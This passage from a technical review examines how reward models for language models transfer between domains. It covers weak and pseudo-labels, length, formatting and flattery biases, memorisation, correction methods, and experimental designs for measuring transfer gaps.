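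These results come from a favourable case. Anchoring raised accuracy in 17 of the 24 combinations of source, target and model family, and the average gain across all 24 was 0.9 points. The gain averaged about 1.5 points for the helpfulness datasets and 0.3 for the harmlessness ones.

Anchoring also helped when the Llama reward models chose the best of four answers to UltraFeedback prompts. It raised the share of best answers found by 3.7 points for the model trained on HelpSteer3, 1.1 for the Anthropic Helpful model and 1.9 for the model trained on UltraFeedback itself. Anchoring therefore narrowed the UltraFeedback model's lead over the HelpSteer3 model but slightly widened its lead over the Anthropic Helpful model.

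The clearest failure was the Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. Without anchoring, it scored 59.4%, the same as the small model that had supplied its labels. With anchoring, it scored 56.8%. A penalty 100 times as strong lowered accuracy further, to 54.3%, and anchoring the middle layers instead gave 55.4%. Training on the original HelpSteer3 labels gave only 58.4%, so the small model's labeling mistakes can't be the main problem.

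A competing method, SEAM, did much better on this pair, scoring 67.6%. In SEAM, the large untrained model writes reasons based on general principles, and the small model uses them to relabel the training pairs. But the resulting reward model scored only 64.2% on HelpSteer3 itself, compared with 76.1% for anchoring. Relabeling the HelpSteer3 pairs thus helped even though protecting the representations did not, which suggests that HelpSteer3's annotators and Anthropic's crowdworkers applied different standards.

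All the anchored models were trained on a weaker model's labels, so the results are limited evidence about human labels. An unconstrained large model may learn to copy the small model's mistakes, and anchoring may help mainly by making that harder. Anchoring did reduce the average loss from weak labels, but it couldn't affect the transfer gap, which Le and colleagues calculated from models trained on the original labels without anchoring.

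Human labels contain different errors. Anchoring might stop a model from memorising annotators' careless choices, but it would be harder to stop the model from learning a consistent habit, such as favouring longer answers. The original representations probably already encode length, so the new scoring layer could learn to reward it without changing them much. Training on the original labels with and without anchoring would show whether the method reduces the transfer gap itself.

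### Labels from a stronger model

The missing comparisons can also come from a stronger model, an approach called pseudo-labelling. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested it on three domain shifts: from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, from a Reddit forum for engineers to one for cooks, and from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence. The teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, generated answers to the target prompts. The researchers paired each generated answer with the original human answer and always labelled the teacher's as preferred.

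The study evaluates policies rather than the accuracy of reward models. The table shows the percentage of target-domain answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy that the judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano, preferred to the human reference. Preference training here means DPO.

| Example answers | Preference pairs | News summaries | Cooking advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, source domain | None | 36.1 | 60.1 |
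| Human, source domain | Human, source domain | 58.1 | 61.5 |
| Human, target domain | None | 54.9 | 64.9 |
| Human, target domain | Human, source domain | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| Teacher, target domain | None | 83.4 | 76.0 |
| Teacher, target domain | Teacher against human, target domain | 78.5 | 75.5 |

Training on the teacher's answers brought large gains, but training on the preference pairs built from them did not. A policy that only imitated the teacher's summaries won 83.4% of the time, and DPO on the pseudo-labelled pairs lowered this to 78.5%. None of the other preference methods tested on this model and task beat imitation with the full set of pairs either. With a tenth of the data, KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, did slightly better than imitation (84.4% against 83.7%). In the safety test, DPO badly hurt the other base model, OLMo-3-7B. After imitation, 95.6%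 of its answers to requests about violence passed OpenAI's moderation filter, but only 63.1% did after DPO.

The choice of judge also favours policies that imitate the teacher. In a check of 200 of the pseudo-labelled pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's answer to the human one in 96.5% of the news pairs and 97.5% of the cooking pairs. The same model then compared the policies' answers with human references, so a policy that wrote exactly like the teacher would win nearly every time, even if it had learned nothing about what readers of news or cooking advice prefer.

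Karouzos and colleagues show that the teacher's summaries have to come from the target domain. A policy trained to imitate the teacher's summaries of Reddit posts had a win rate of only 44.2% on news. Training on a tenth of the teacher's news summaries worked as well as training on the full set (83.7%), so the policy needed relatively few examples to learn how the teacher summarises news.

The policies also lost variety. The team sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 news articles and measured how much the summaries of the same article differed in meaning, as one minus their average similarity. The score was 0.46 for a policy trained to imitate human summaries of Reddit posts, 0.30 for one trained to imitate human news summaries, and 0.07 for one trained to imitate the teacher. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the pseudo-labelled pairs preserved more variety than imitating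 the teacher did, with scores of 0.22 and 0.25 for the two algorithms tested.

Some of this loss may be harmless, since summaries of the same article should agree on the facts. But the policies trained on the teacher's data also learned a template. About 10% of their summaries opened with "The article discusses" and continued in a fixed pattern, close to the teacher's own rate of 10.5%. The rate was about 0.2% in human summaries and in summaries from policies trained only on source data.

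A reward model trained on these pairs could learn the same shortcut. The teacher always writes the preferred answer and a person writes the rejected one, so the model can fit every label by detecting the teacher's style, without measuring quality. Detecting that style is useless in best-of-N sampling, where one policy writes all the candidates. Karouzos and colleagues trained reward models on the pairs for reinforcement learning, but they report only how the resulting policies performed.

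*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) shows that the way pairs are built can strongly affect a reward model. It trains a scoring layer to prefer image captions from the web to deliberately altered versions of them. Two scoring layers trained on different halves of the alterations tied on the main benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging whether a caption described things that weren't in the image.

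A safer design has the stronger model compare answers from the same mix of writers, so that authorship doesn't reveal the label. The UltraMedical and counselling teams did roughly this when they had OpenAI models rate answers from several language models. Unlike DIAL and anchoring, this method provides information about which answers in the target domain are better, but by the stronger model's standard. The AI judges in Jha's study agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, so a hospital that relied on AI labels could end up with a reward model that is well adapted to its patients' questions but ranks the answers more as a layperson would.

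## Length, formatting and politeness learned from preference data

A rule that uses only length can have a large transfer gap. Le and colleagues report how often the preferred answer is the longer one in each of their six datasets, and these shares give the rule's accuracy. The table shows its pairwise accuracy in per cent, ignoring ties in length.

| Dataset | Always choose the longer answer | Always choose the shorter answer |
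|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 59 | 41 |
| HelpSteer3 | 56 | 44 |
| UltraFeedback | 56 | 44 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 43 | 57 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 38 | 62 |
| RAIL | 34 | 66 |

A model that could measure only length would learn from Anthropic Helpful to choose the longer answer, which is right for 34% of RAIL pairs. If it were trained on RAIL instead, it would learn to choose the shorter answer and be right for 66%, so the transfer gap on RAIL is 32 points. The same calculation gives a gap of 24 points on PKU-SafeRLHF. A likely reason for the reversal is that the safer answer to a dangerous request is often a brief refusal, while the harmful one gives instructions.

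Le and colleagues did not test transfer between the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, so their results don't show how much of this gap a full reward model would have. Length also can't explain the gaps they did measure. The longer answer wins more often than not in all three helpfulness datasets, so moving the length rule from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful would create no gap, yet the measured gap was 11.7 points.

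If length were the only feature, a reward model trained on Anthropic Helpful would give the longer answer a bonus of ln(0.59/0.41), or 0.36. A full reward model combines length with many other features. There, a bonus of that size would not change the ranking when a glaring error lowers one answer's score by 3 points, but it would reverse the ranking when the shorter answer is otherwise better by only 0.2.

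Pooling datasets with opposite length preferences may not cancel the length bonus. Anthropic Helpful has about 15 times as many pairs as RAIL, so the longer answer is still preferred in 57% of the pooled pairs, and the bonus falls only to 0.30. A neural network can do better by learning to score longer answers higher on ordinary requests and shorter answers higher on dangerous ones, but only if its training data include both kinds of request.

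### What reward models memorise

A length rule would fit these labels, but that doesn't prove that reward models learn one. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied what they do learn by training 25 reward models on overlapping parts of the same dataset. Each preference pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other 5. The pair's memorisation score is

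average probability the 20 models give to the preferred answer − average probability the 5 models give to it.

Suppose the 20 models trained on a pair give the preferred answer an average probability of 0.85, and the 5 models not trained on it give an average of 0.45. The score is the difference, 0.40, which means that models rank the pair correctly only if they have trained on it. If both averages are high, the score is near zero, and a rule learned from other pairs is enough to rank this one correctly.

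The team used two datasets, PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 people in 38 countries, with answers from 21 language models. The English part of Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs, with all answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The team kept each person's pairs together when splitting the data, so every held-out pair came from someone whose preferences were not in the training data.

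They then measured 84 features of each answer, such as its length, emotion and politeness, and added facts about the users and the answering models. They trained a small neural network to predict the reward models' probabilities from these features, and used a standard method (SHAP) to divide each prediction into contributions from individual features. The table shows the average size of the contributions from each group of features, which is meaningful only relative to the other groups.

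| Group of features | PRISM, trained on | PRISM, held out | Community, trained on | Community, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| How strongly people preferred it | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal, disclaimers and similar | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| User's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
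| Politeness | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Length and complexity influence the reward models about twice as much on held-out pairs as on training pairs. The models learned that longer, more complex answers usually win and memorised individual exceptions, so on new pairs they have only the general rule. In a separate analysis of PRISM, the pairs with the highest memorisation scores tended to have very brief preferred answers, sometimes a single word. More data may help, since WorldPM's excess reliance on length shrank as it trained on 15 million forum pairs, but most specialist datasets are closer in size to PRISM or smaller.

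The reward models also easily ranked pairs in which the preferred answer did what the user asked, but did much worse on held-out pairs in which the preferred answer was a refusal. A reward model trained mostly on everyday conversation might therefore score justified refusals too low in a field where they are common.

In PRISM, the strongest influence on memorisation was which model had written the answer. Users consistently liked some of the 21 models more than others, and the reward models' average scores ranked them in nearly the same order. When an answer from an unpopular model won, the reward models often got the pair wrong unless they had trained on it. The reward models also did worse when one model had written both answers, as happens in best-of-N sampling.

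In Community Alignment, the user's background mattered more than length. Held-out accuracy fell sharply for users with at most a secondary education, although the reward models were given no information about education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics, but almost all of these users had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. Education and recruitment wave overlap too closely to separate their effects. In either case, a change in who supplies the labels can act like a change of domain, even when the same model writes every answer.

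The reward models also used much of their capacity to widen the score gap between responses in training pairs where people had a strong preference, but they did not rank similar new pairs much better as a result. In PRISM, this was partly by design, because the training loss included a term that encouraged wider gaps on such pairs. The loss for Community Alignment had no such term, yet the pattern was stronger there.

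Some of the memorisation comes from long training. The team trained for three passes, but held-out accuracy was best after the first, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment, and then fell to 63% and 69%. These results are from a 1-billion-parameter model, and a smaller check on a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results. Individual scores are noisy because there were only five held-out models per pair.

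The experiment shows that reward models learn shortcuts specific to their dataset, but it doesn't measure how much those shortcuts hurt performance in another domain, because the held-out pairs came from new users of the same dataset. The feature analysis also finds associations rather than causes. For example, longer answers may be more informative, and the analysis can't completely separate length from informativeness.

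### Lists, jargon and vague answers

Rewriting an answer to change one feature at a time gives better evidence of a bias. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each answer to exaggerate one feature, then to rewrite that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original answer, so that both versions had traces of rewriting.

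For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The team compared the majority choice with those of four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork collection of preference pairs. The main measure is the miscalibration rate, the share of pairs on which a reward model and the human majority disagree; random choices would give a rate of about 50%.

On average, the reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the rate was over 50%, which is worse than chance. The models favored jargon and vague answers far more often than people did. They also favored lists, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of those pairs. A strong preference for formatting is therefore not always a style bias.

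Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one answer used a list, annotators preferred that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time. Reward models could have learned to favour both features from these labels, though they seem to have greatly exaggerated the slight preference for jargon.

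The training labels don't explain the reward models' preference for vague answers as well. Vagueness correlated with human preference about as strongly in the training pairs as in the controlled test, where the reward models favored vague answers much more than people did. The models may have learned the preference through a related feature, such as the number of topics an answer covers, or inherited it from the underlying language model.

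These results also don't isolate the effect of changing domain. The questions about vagueness came mostly from research on language processing, a more specialised field than most of the training data covers, while those for length, lists and jargon came from Arena users. But the study includes no reward model trained on comparisons from that field, so it can't show whether suitable training data would have prevented the bias.

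AI-generated labels can introduce other preferences, such as one for flattery. In the same study, three AI judges, all since superseded, chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A reward model trained on such a judge's labels could learn to favour flattery even if the prompts and answers all came from the target domain.

### Politeness, flattery and compliance

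An answer can be polite without being flattering or compliant, though people often treat all three as one habit of being agreeable. Suppose a patient on warfarin writes that ibuprofen must be safe because a friend takes both. A polite answer might thank the patient for checking and then explain the risk of bleeding. A flattering answer would praise the patient's reasoning or agree with it. If the patient asks for a dose, a compliant answer supplies one. A reward model does little harm here if it favours courteous wording, but it could be dangerous if it favours agreement or compliance.

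The evidence on politeness is limited. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found politeness markers almost equally often in the preferred and rejected answers in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The correlation between these markers and preference was about −0.007, so they were almost useless for predicting which answer was preferred.

This result probably understates any relationship, because the counts seem to include the whole conversation. Oprea and Bâra give an average length of 956 characters for the preferred side. Le and colleagues found that preferred answers in Anthropic Helpful average 56 tokens, or roughly 250 characters, and adding the 162-token prompt brings the total to about 950 characters. Both sides of a pair share the earlier conversation, so including it doesn't change the difference in markers between the two answers. But it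 makes the totals vary more from pair to pair, which pushes the correlation towards zero.

The analysis also pools the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, which can hide opposite tendencies. For example, annotators prefer the longer answer in 59% of the helpfulness pairs and 43% of the harmlessness pairs, but in about 55% of the two together. They might likewise favour a polite refusal of a dangerous request but dislike polite padding in an answer about cooking.

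Verhoeven and colleagues measured politeness in the answers alone and also found little influence. On held-out pairs, politeness contributed about a seventh as much as length and complexity in PRISM, and about a third as much in Community Alignment. Neither study changed an answer's politeness while keeping its content fixed, and neither tested a reward model in another domain. So there is no good evidence yet that general preference data teaches reward models to overvalue politeness, but no strong test has shown that it doesn't.

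Studies of agreement with the user have found larger effects. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added the user's suggested answer to the prompt. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each reward model then favoured the user's suggestion.

| Reward model | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion |
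|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Allen AI, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa (older) | 63.3 | 60.2 |

Ideally, the first column would be 0 and the second 100. Even the best model adopted nearly a quarter of the wrong suggestions on questions it could otherwise answer.

The comparison also suggests that the bias comes from both the underlying language model and the reward training. The three Skywork models had the same kind of reward training but different underlying language models, and their rates for wrong suggestions range from 24% to 43%, so the preference data can't be the only cause. The Skywork and Allen AI models built on Llama-3.1-8B differ mainly in their reward training, and their rates are 31% and 58%. But each model faced a slightly different set of questions,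 and the two developers' methods differ in more than their data. Training one language model on equal amounts of data from several source domains would isolate the effect of the data, but none of these studies did that.

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test of flattery, the four reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did. Despite the similar overall rates, the models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs, because they favoured flattery in different cases.

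### Training on counterexamples

More preference data might correct a bias that a reward model learned from earlier preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer. For example, a concise rejected answer might become wordy. The label stayed the same, so the wordy answer was still the rejected one. They mixed these pairs with Arena comparisons and fine-tuned the reward models on them.

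Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

The rise for lists occurred because the reward models had scored lists higher about as often as people preferred them, and the new pairs always labeled the list as the worse answer. The method removes a preference whether or not people share it. A developer should therefore find out how much the target users like a feature before training against it, and those users may differ from the crowdworkers who judged these answers.

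The gains might also be smaller on ordinary answers. GPT-4o exaggerated the features in both the training and test pairs, following the same kind of instructions, so the reward models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's vague answers better than vague answers from other sources.

These results are the best evidence here that preference data can change a style bias, because the team changed the data and then measured the bias again. They don't show that the original bias came from out-of-domain pairs.

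### Removing a feature from the model

It is also possible to correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Fein and colleagues took correct answers to school mathematics problems and had a language model write longer versions of them. They averaged the reward model's internal representations of the long answers and subtracted the average for the short ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for verbosity. Before the reward model computes a score, the method removes that direction from the representation h:

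h_new = h − (p · h)p.

The test paired a wrong answer with a short correct one and with a long correct one. A model without a length bias should choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. The older DeBERTa model did much better when the correct answer was long, showing the familiar bias toward length. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was long, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer. Their developers had selected the training data to discourage a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

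Removing the direction narrowed the gap for both kinds of model. The five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the general benchmark, fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, the share of correct choices rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%, which suggests that the correction did no harm.

The correction carried over to general prompts. On RewardBench 2, it reduced the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and answer length from 0.61 to 0.07, but raised it from 0.27 to 0.31 for the Llama-based Skywork model, which had penalised long answers in mathematics. A single reward model can therefore score long answers too low in one field while its scores rise with length elsewhere. Raising its scores for long answers everywhere is right only if they are too low everywhere, which a correlation can't establish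 because longer answers to some prompts really are better.

The same method reduced the reward models' bias against stated uncertainty. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The test questions covered general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but the bias could matter more in medicine, where an honest answer often requires stating uncertainty.

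The method failed to correct the reward models' bias toward agreeing with the user, because a correction that made them resist wrong suggestions also made them reject correct ones. Fein and colleagues also found no simple fix for the reward models' sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models. Correlations between reward scores and these styles averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. This fits the finding in PRISM that reward models learn which model wrote an answer.

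### Choosing corrections without labels

A correction chosen for one domain may be wrong for another. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose corrections for each new dataset without preference labels from it. They first use labelled source data to prepare a correction for each of several features, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. Each correction changes only the final scoring layer, and they limit its strength so that accuracy on the source data drops very little.

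For a new dataset, the method ranks the features twice, once by how strongly the scores vary with each feature across the new answers and once by how much the prepared correction would change the scores. It then corrects for the features with the best combined rank. For example, if scores in the new dataset depend heavily on length and hardly at all on confidence, the method corrects for length first.

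Combining several corrections raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench and by 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench, a test of biases in AI judges. The largest gain, 18.0 points, was on Arena votes selected because style and preference conflict. Average accuracy on those votes rose from about 33% to about 51%, so the corrections stopped style from misleading the models but left them little better than guessing.

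Models do better on all three tests when they ignore style, so removing a dependence on style should nearly always help there. It may not help in a real target domain. The method finds the features that most influence the reward model's scores, but without labels it can't show whether target users would agree with that influence. The clinicians on MOOVE favoured answers they rated as clear and complete, so if longer answers were more complete, a strong dependence on length might be partly correct. A few hundred labelled comparisons from the target domain would show whether a correction helps or hurts.

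### When a correction moves the bias

Successfully removing one bias from a reward model can make the chosen answers worse. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a long answer, 0.8 for a confident tone and 0.5 for being correct. A long, cautious, correct answer scores 1.5, and a short, confident, wrong one scores 0.8. Without the length bonus, the scores are 0.5 and 0.8, so the wrong answer ranks higher because length no longer offsets the bonus for confidence.

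Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, produced a similar effect in policy training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

new score = original score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

The penalty weight λ was set to 0, 4 or 8, and each run was repeated four times. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open-ended answers. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

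Lamparth and colleagues explain this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. The length penalty probably also contributes directly. With λ at 4, adding a 50-token caveat lowers an answer's score by 2 points, so the penalty discourages caveats even if the reward model has no preference for confidence. In both cases, a developer who checked only length would conclude that the correction had worked.

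Ordinary tests of a reward model can miss this problem because they use a fixed set of answers. A developer can estimate how much the scores depend on length in that set and subtract that amount, which guarantees that the dependence measured there is zero. But the policy then writes different answers, in which length, confidence and quality may be related differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set alone can show whether a correction succeeded or instead moved the bias or went too far, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported the evidence needed to determine this.

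The same reasoning applies to a change of domain, because a correction estimated on general chat depends on how features correlate there. Extra length may be mostly padding in chat but mostly warnings in answers about drug safety, so a length penalty that removes padding from chat would remove warnings from those answers. None of these studies has estimated a correction on general preference data and tested it in a specialised field.

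Unlike most researchers, Liu and colleagues used a corrected reward model in both best-of-N sampling and policy training. The answers became less wordy and less sycophantic, and an AI judge rated their overall quality about the same. But the judge did not rate confidence separately. If the correction had made the answers more confident, as Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty did, the evaluation would have missed it unless it also lowered the quality rating.

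## How to measure transfer

Several experiments so far lack the comparison needed to answer their main question. UltraMedical, for example, did not train a reward model on medical pairs alone. A sound test starts with four reward models built from the same language model, all scored on the same held-out pairs from the target domain.

### Four models from one base

Suppose a developer has 4,000 preference pairs from clinicians and 4,000 general ones.

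| Reward model | Clinician pairs | General pairs |
|---|---|---|
| General only | 0 | 4,000 |
| Domain only | 4,000 | 0 |
| Full mixture | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Fixed-budget mixture | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The transfer gap is the domain-only model's accuracy minus the general-only model's, which measures the accuracy lost by collecting no clinician comparisons. The full mixture's accuracy minus the domain-only model's shows whether a developer who already has clinician pairs should add general ones. A negative difference is negative transfer. If the difference is positive, the general pairs may teach the model something clinicians care about, or the model may simply benefit from twice as many pairs and updates.

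The fixed-budget mixture distinguishes between these explanations because it is trained on as many pairs, for as many updates, as the domain-only model. If it beats the domain-only model, the general pairs improved the model in a way that the 2,000 clinician pairs they replaced would not have. If it loses to the domain-only model but the full mixture wins, adding general pairs helps, but each one helps less than another clinician pair would.

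A tie is harder to interpret, because 2,000 clinician pairs may have been enough on their own. The counselling experiment's result was ambiguous for the same reason, since the model trained on an even mixture scored within half a point of the counselling-only model. A fifth model, trained on 2,000 clinician pairs alone, would show whether that many pairs are enough.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two broad preference collections, Tulu (270,000 pairs) and Skywork (80,000 pairs), separately and together. They did not hold the total number of pairs fixed. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked the one right answer out of four. The average includes a sixth test, on questions with several right answers.

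| Training pairs | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Staying on topic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 75.4 | 45.0 | 63.9 | 86.7 | 76.2 | 69.4 |
| Skywork | 62.5 | 38.1 | 66.7 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 70.5 |
| Both | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 72.8 |

Adding Tulu data to Skywork raised the factuality score by 11.8 points, and adding Skywork data to Tulu raised the score for staying on topic by 14.5. More data alone would be unlikely to improve different skills depending on which collection was added, so content probably explains most of these gains. The smaller gain in the average score could still come from quantity. Malik and colleagues also report only the best of several runs for each combination, chosen by its score on this same benchmark, which favours combinations they tried more often.

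*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that does hold the total fixed, but it varies the source of the answers rather than the subject. For some prompts, the training pairs contained answers from the policy itself, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and for the rest they contained UltraFeedback's answers from other models. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, labelled every pair, so the standard of judgement stayed the same. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent.

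| Share of prompts with the policy's own answers | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on the policy's answers | 66.0 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 61.6 | 58.7 |
| Tested on UltraFeedback's answers | 63.0 | 73.2 | 75.8 | 75.4 | 76.2 |

The transfer gap is 7.3 points in one direction and 13.2 in the other, but training on an even mixture of the two sources loses only 2.0 points on the policy's answers and 0.4 on UltraFeedback's. As with the counselling pairs, mixing caused only a small loss when the two sources shared a standard.

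Each of the four models needs suitable training settings. Malik and colleagues found that two passes through the data sometimes worked better than one, and a small dataset may need more passes than a large one. A developer should choose these settings on separate validation pairs and count those pairs toward the clinician budget. If the domain-only model is badly tuned, general data can look better than it is, which may have happened with PKU-SafeRLHF.

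Chance also affects the measured difference between two models, and comparing them on the same test pairs reduces its effect. Suppose that, out of n test pairs, only model 1 gets b right and only model 2 gets c right. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is about √(b + c)/n. With 1,000 pairs, b = 60 and c = 40, the difference is 2 percentage points with a standard error of 1, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 4. This standard error covers only the choice of test pairs. Repeating each training run with several random seeds shows how much the models vary.

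### How many domain pairs the general data replaces

Comparing the four models shows the effect of general data at only one amount of domain data, and the effect usually depends on that amount. To measure how it changes, a developer can train one series of models on increasing numbers of domain pairs and a second series on the same pairs plus a fixed general set. If a model trained on n domain pairs plus the general set is as accurate as one trained on m domain pairs alone, the general set replaces m − n domain pairs.

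The figures below are invented. They assume that accuracy with clinician pairs alone rises by 4 points each time their number doubles.

| Clinician pairs | Accuracy without general data | Accuracy with general data | Clinician pairs needed to match it alone | Pairs replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 66 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 62 | 70 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 66 | 72 | 2,800 | 1,800 |
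| 2,000 | 70 | 74 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 4,000 | 74 | 76 | 5,700 | 1,700 |
| 8,000 | 78 | 77 | 6,700 | −1,300 |

With 2,000 clinician pairs, adding the general set helps as much as collecting 2,000 more clinician pairs. At the earlier estimate of $31 per pair for labels from three experts, that saves the developer about $62,000. With 8,000 clinician pairs, adding the general set makes the reward model worse, and the developer would do as well with 6,700 clinician pairs alone.

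The general set adds 8 points of accuracy at 500 clinician pairs and only 4 at 2,000, but it replaces more pairs at 2,000 because each further point of accuracy takes more clinician pairs than the last. For the same reason, a small error in measured accuracy becomes a large error in the estimated number of pairs replaced. If the 76% in the table could be off by a point either way, the general set might replace from about 800 to 2,700 pairs.

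A curve of results against the amount of domain data should use random subsets of a single dataset. Wang and colleagues came closest to this when they fine-tuned models, with and without forum training, on different amounts of curated data. Each amount came from a different dataset, though, so a curve through their results would mix the effects of quantity and quality.

### Leakage and shared annotators

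Leakage occurs when test prompts or answers also appear in the training data. It can bias a comparison between sources if only one source contains test material. General collections often take prompts from many public datasets, so they may include some from the target test. The general-only model would then appear to transfer well. Leakage into the underlying language model is less of a problem because all four reward models share that model.

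About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are unreleased questions that people had asked a chatbot, and Malik and colleagues checked them for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations. Models that led the original RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on the new test. Much of that drop comes from harder questions and from having to choose among four answers instead of two. But scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' models than for the team's own, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the older benchmark.

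A developer with a dataset from a single domain should split it by prompt, so that all the answers to a given question are in either the training set or the test set. Splitting by annotator as well shows whether the preferences the model has learned are common among clinicians or specific to those who labeled the training data.

The test labels can also favour one source of training data. If GPT-4 labelled both the domain training pairs and the test, the domain-only model can score higher just by matching GPT-4's habits, which makes the transfer gap look too large. The gap looks too small if GPT-4 labelled the general pairs and the test. Fresh labels from the people who will use the system avoid both errors, and even a few hundred can show how far the original test labels depart from those users' judgement.

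The source of the test answers also matters. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built from, or from closely related models. Building all four reward models from the same base keeps this preference from affecting most comparisons between them.

### Accuracy after accounting for style

A reward model can also gain or lose accuracy because its taste for length or formatting happens to match the test. A regression can estimate how much this matters:

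P(A over B) = σ(w₀Δr + w₁ΔL + w₂ΔH + w₃ΔI + w₄ΔB).

Here Δr is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. ΔL is the difference in length divided by the combined length, and ΔH, ΔI and ΔB are the corresponding differences in headings, list items and bold text. The developer fits the weights to part of the labelled test set. The formula predicts that A is preferred when the sum in brackets is positive, and style-controlled accuracy is the share of the remaining pairs it predicts correctly.

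Suppose A has 300 tokens and B has 100, so ΔL is 0.5. The reward model scores A lower by 0.3, but users chose A. With w₀ and w₁ both 1 and no formatting, the sum is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, which correctly predicts A. With this correction, a reward model that is neutral about length loses nothing when tested on users who like long answers, while a model that had already learned that preference gains little.

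Running the regression separately for each of the four models can help explain a transfer gap. If the domain-only model leads the general-only model by 10 points before the correction and by 3 after it, most of the gap came from how the two models weighted length and formatting, and a few fitted weights could close most of it.

The regression can't remove features that nobody measured, such as a confident tone or jargon. It also gives length the same weight for every prompt, ordinary or dangerous. And it can't separate length from what the extra words say. If longer answers about drugs contain warnings, the length weight w₁ absorbs some of the credit for them, and a reward model that detects those warnings gets too little credit. The weights also come from target labels, so style-controlled accuracy describes the model after a correction rather than as it stands.

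Edited pairs, like those in the tests of verbosity and flattery, deal with the last two problems more directly. An editor takes a correct and an incorrect answer and writes a short and a long version of each without changing the claims. A reward model then compares the long correct answer with the short incorrect one, and the short correct answer with the long incorrect one. If it gets 95% of the first comparisons right and 65% of the second, the 30-point difference is due to length, since the claims are the same in both. Running this test on the general-only and domain-only models would show whether training on general preference data introduces the bias.

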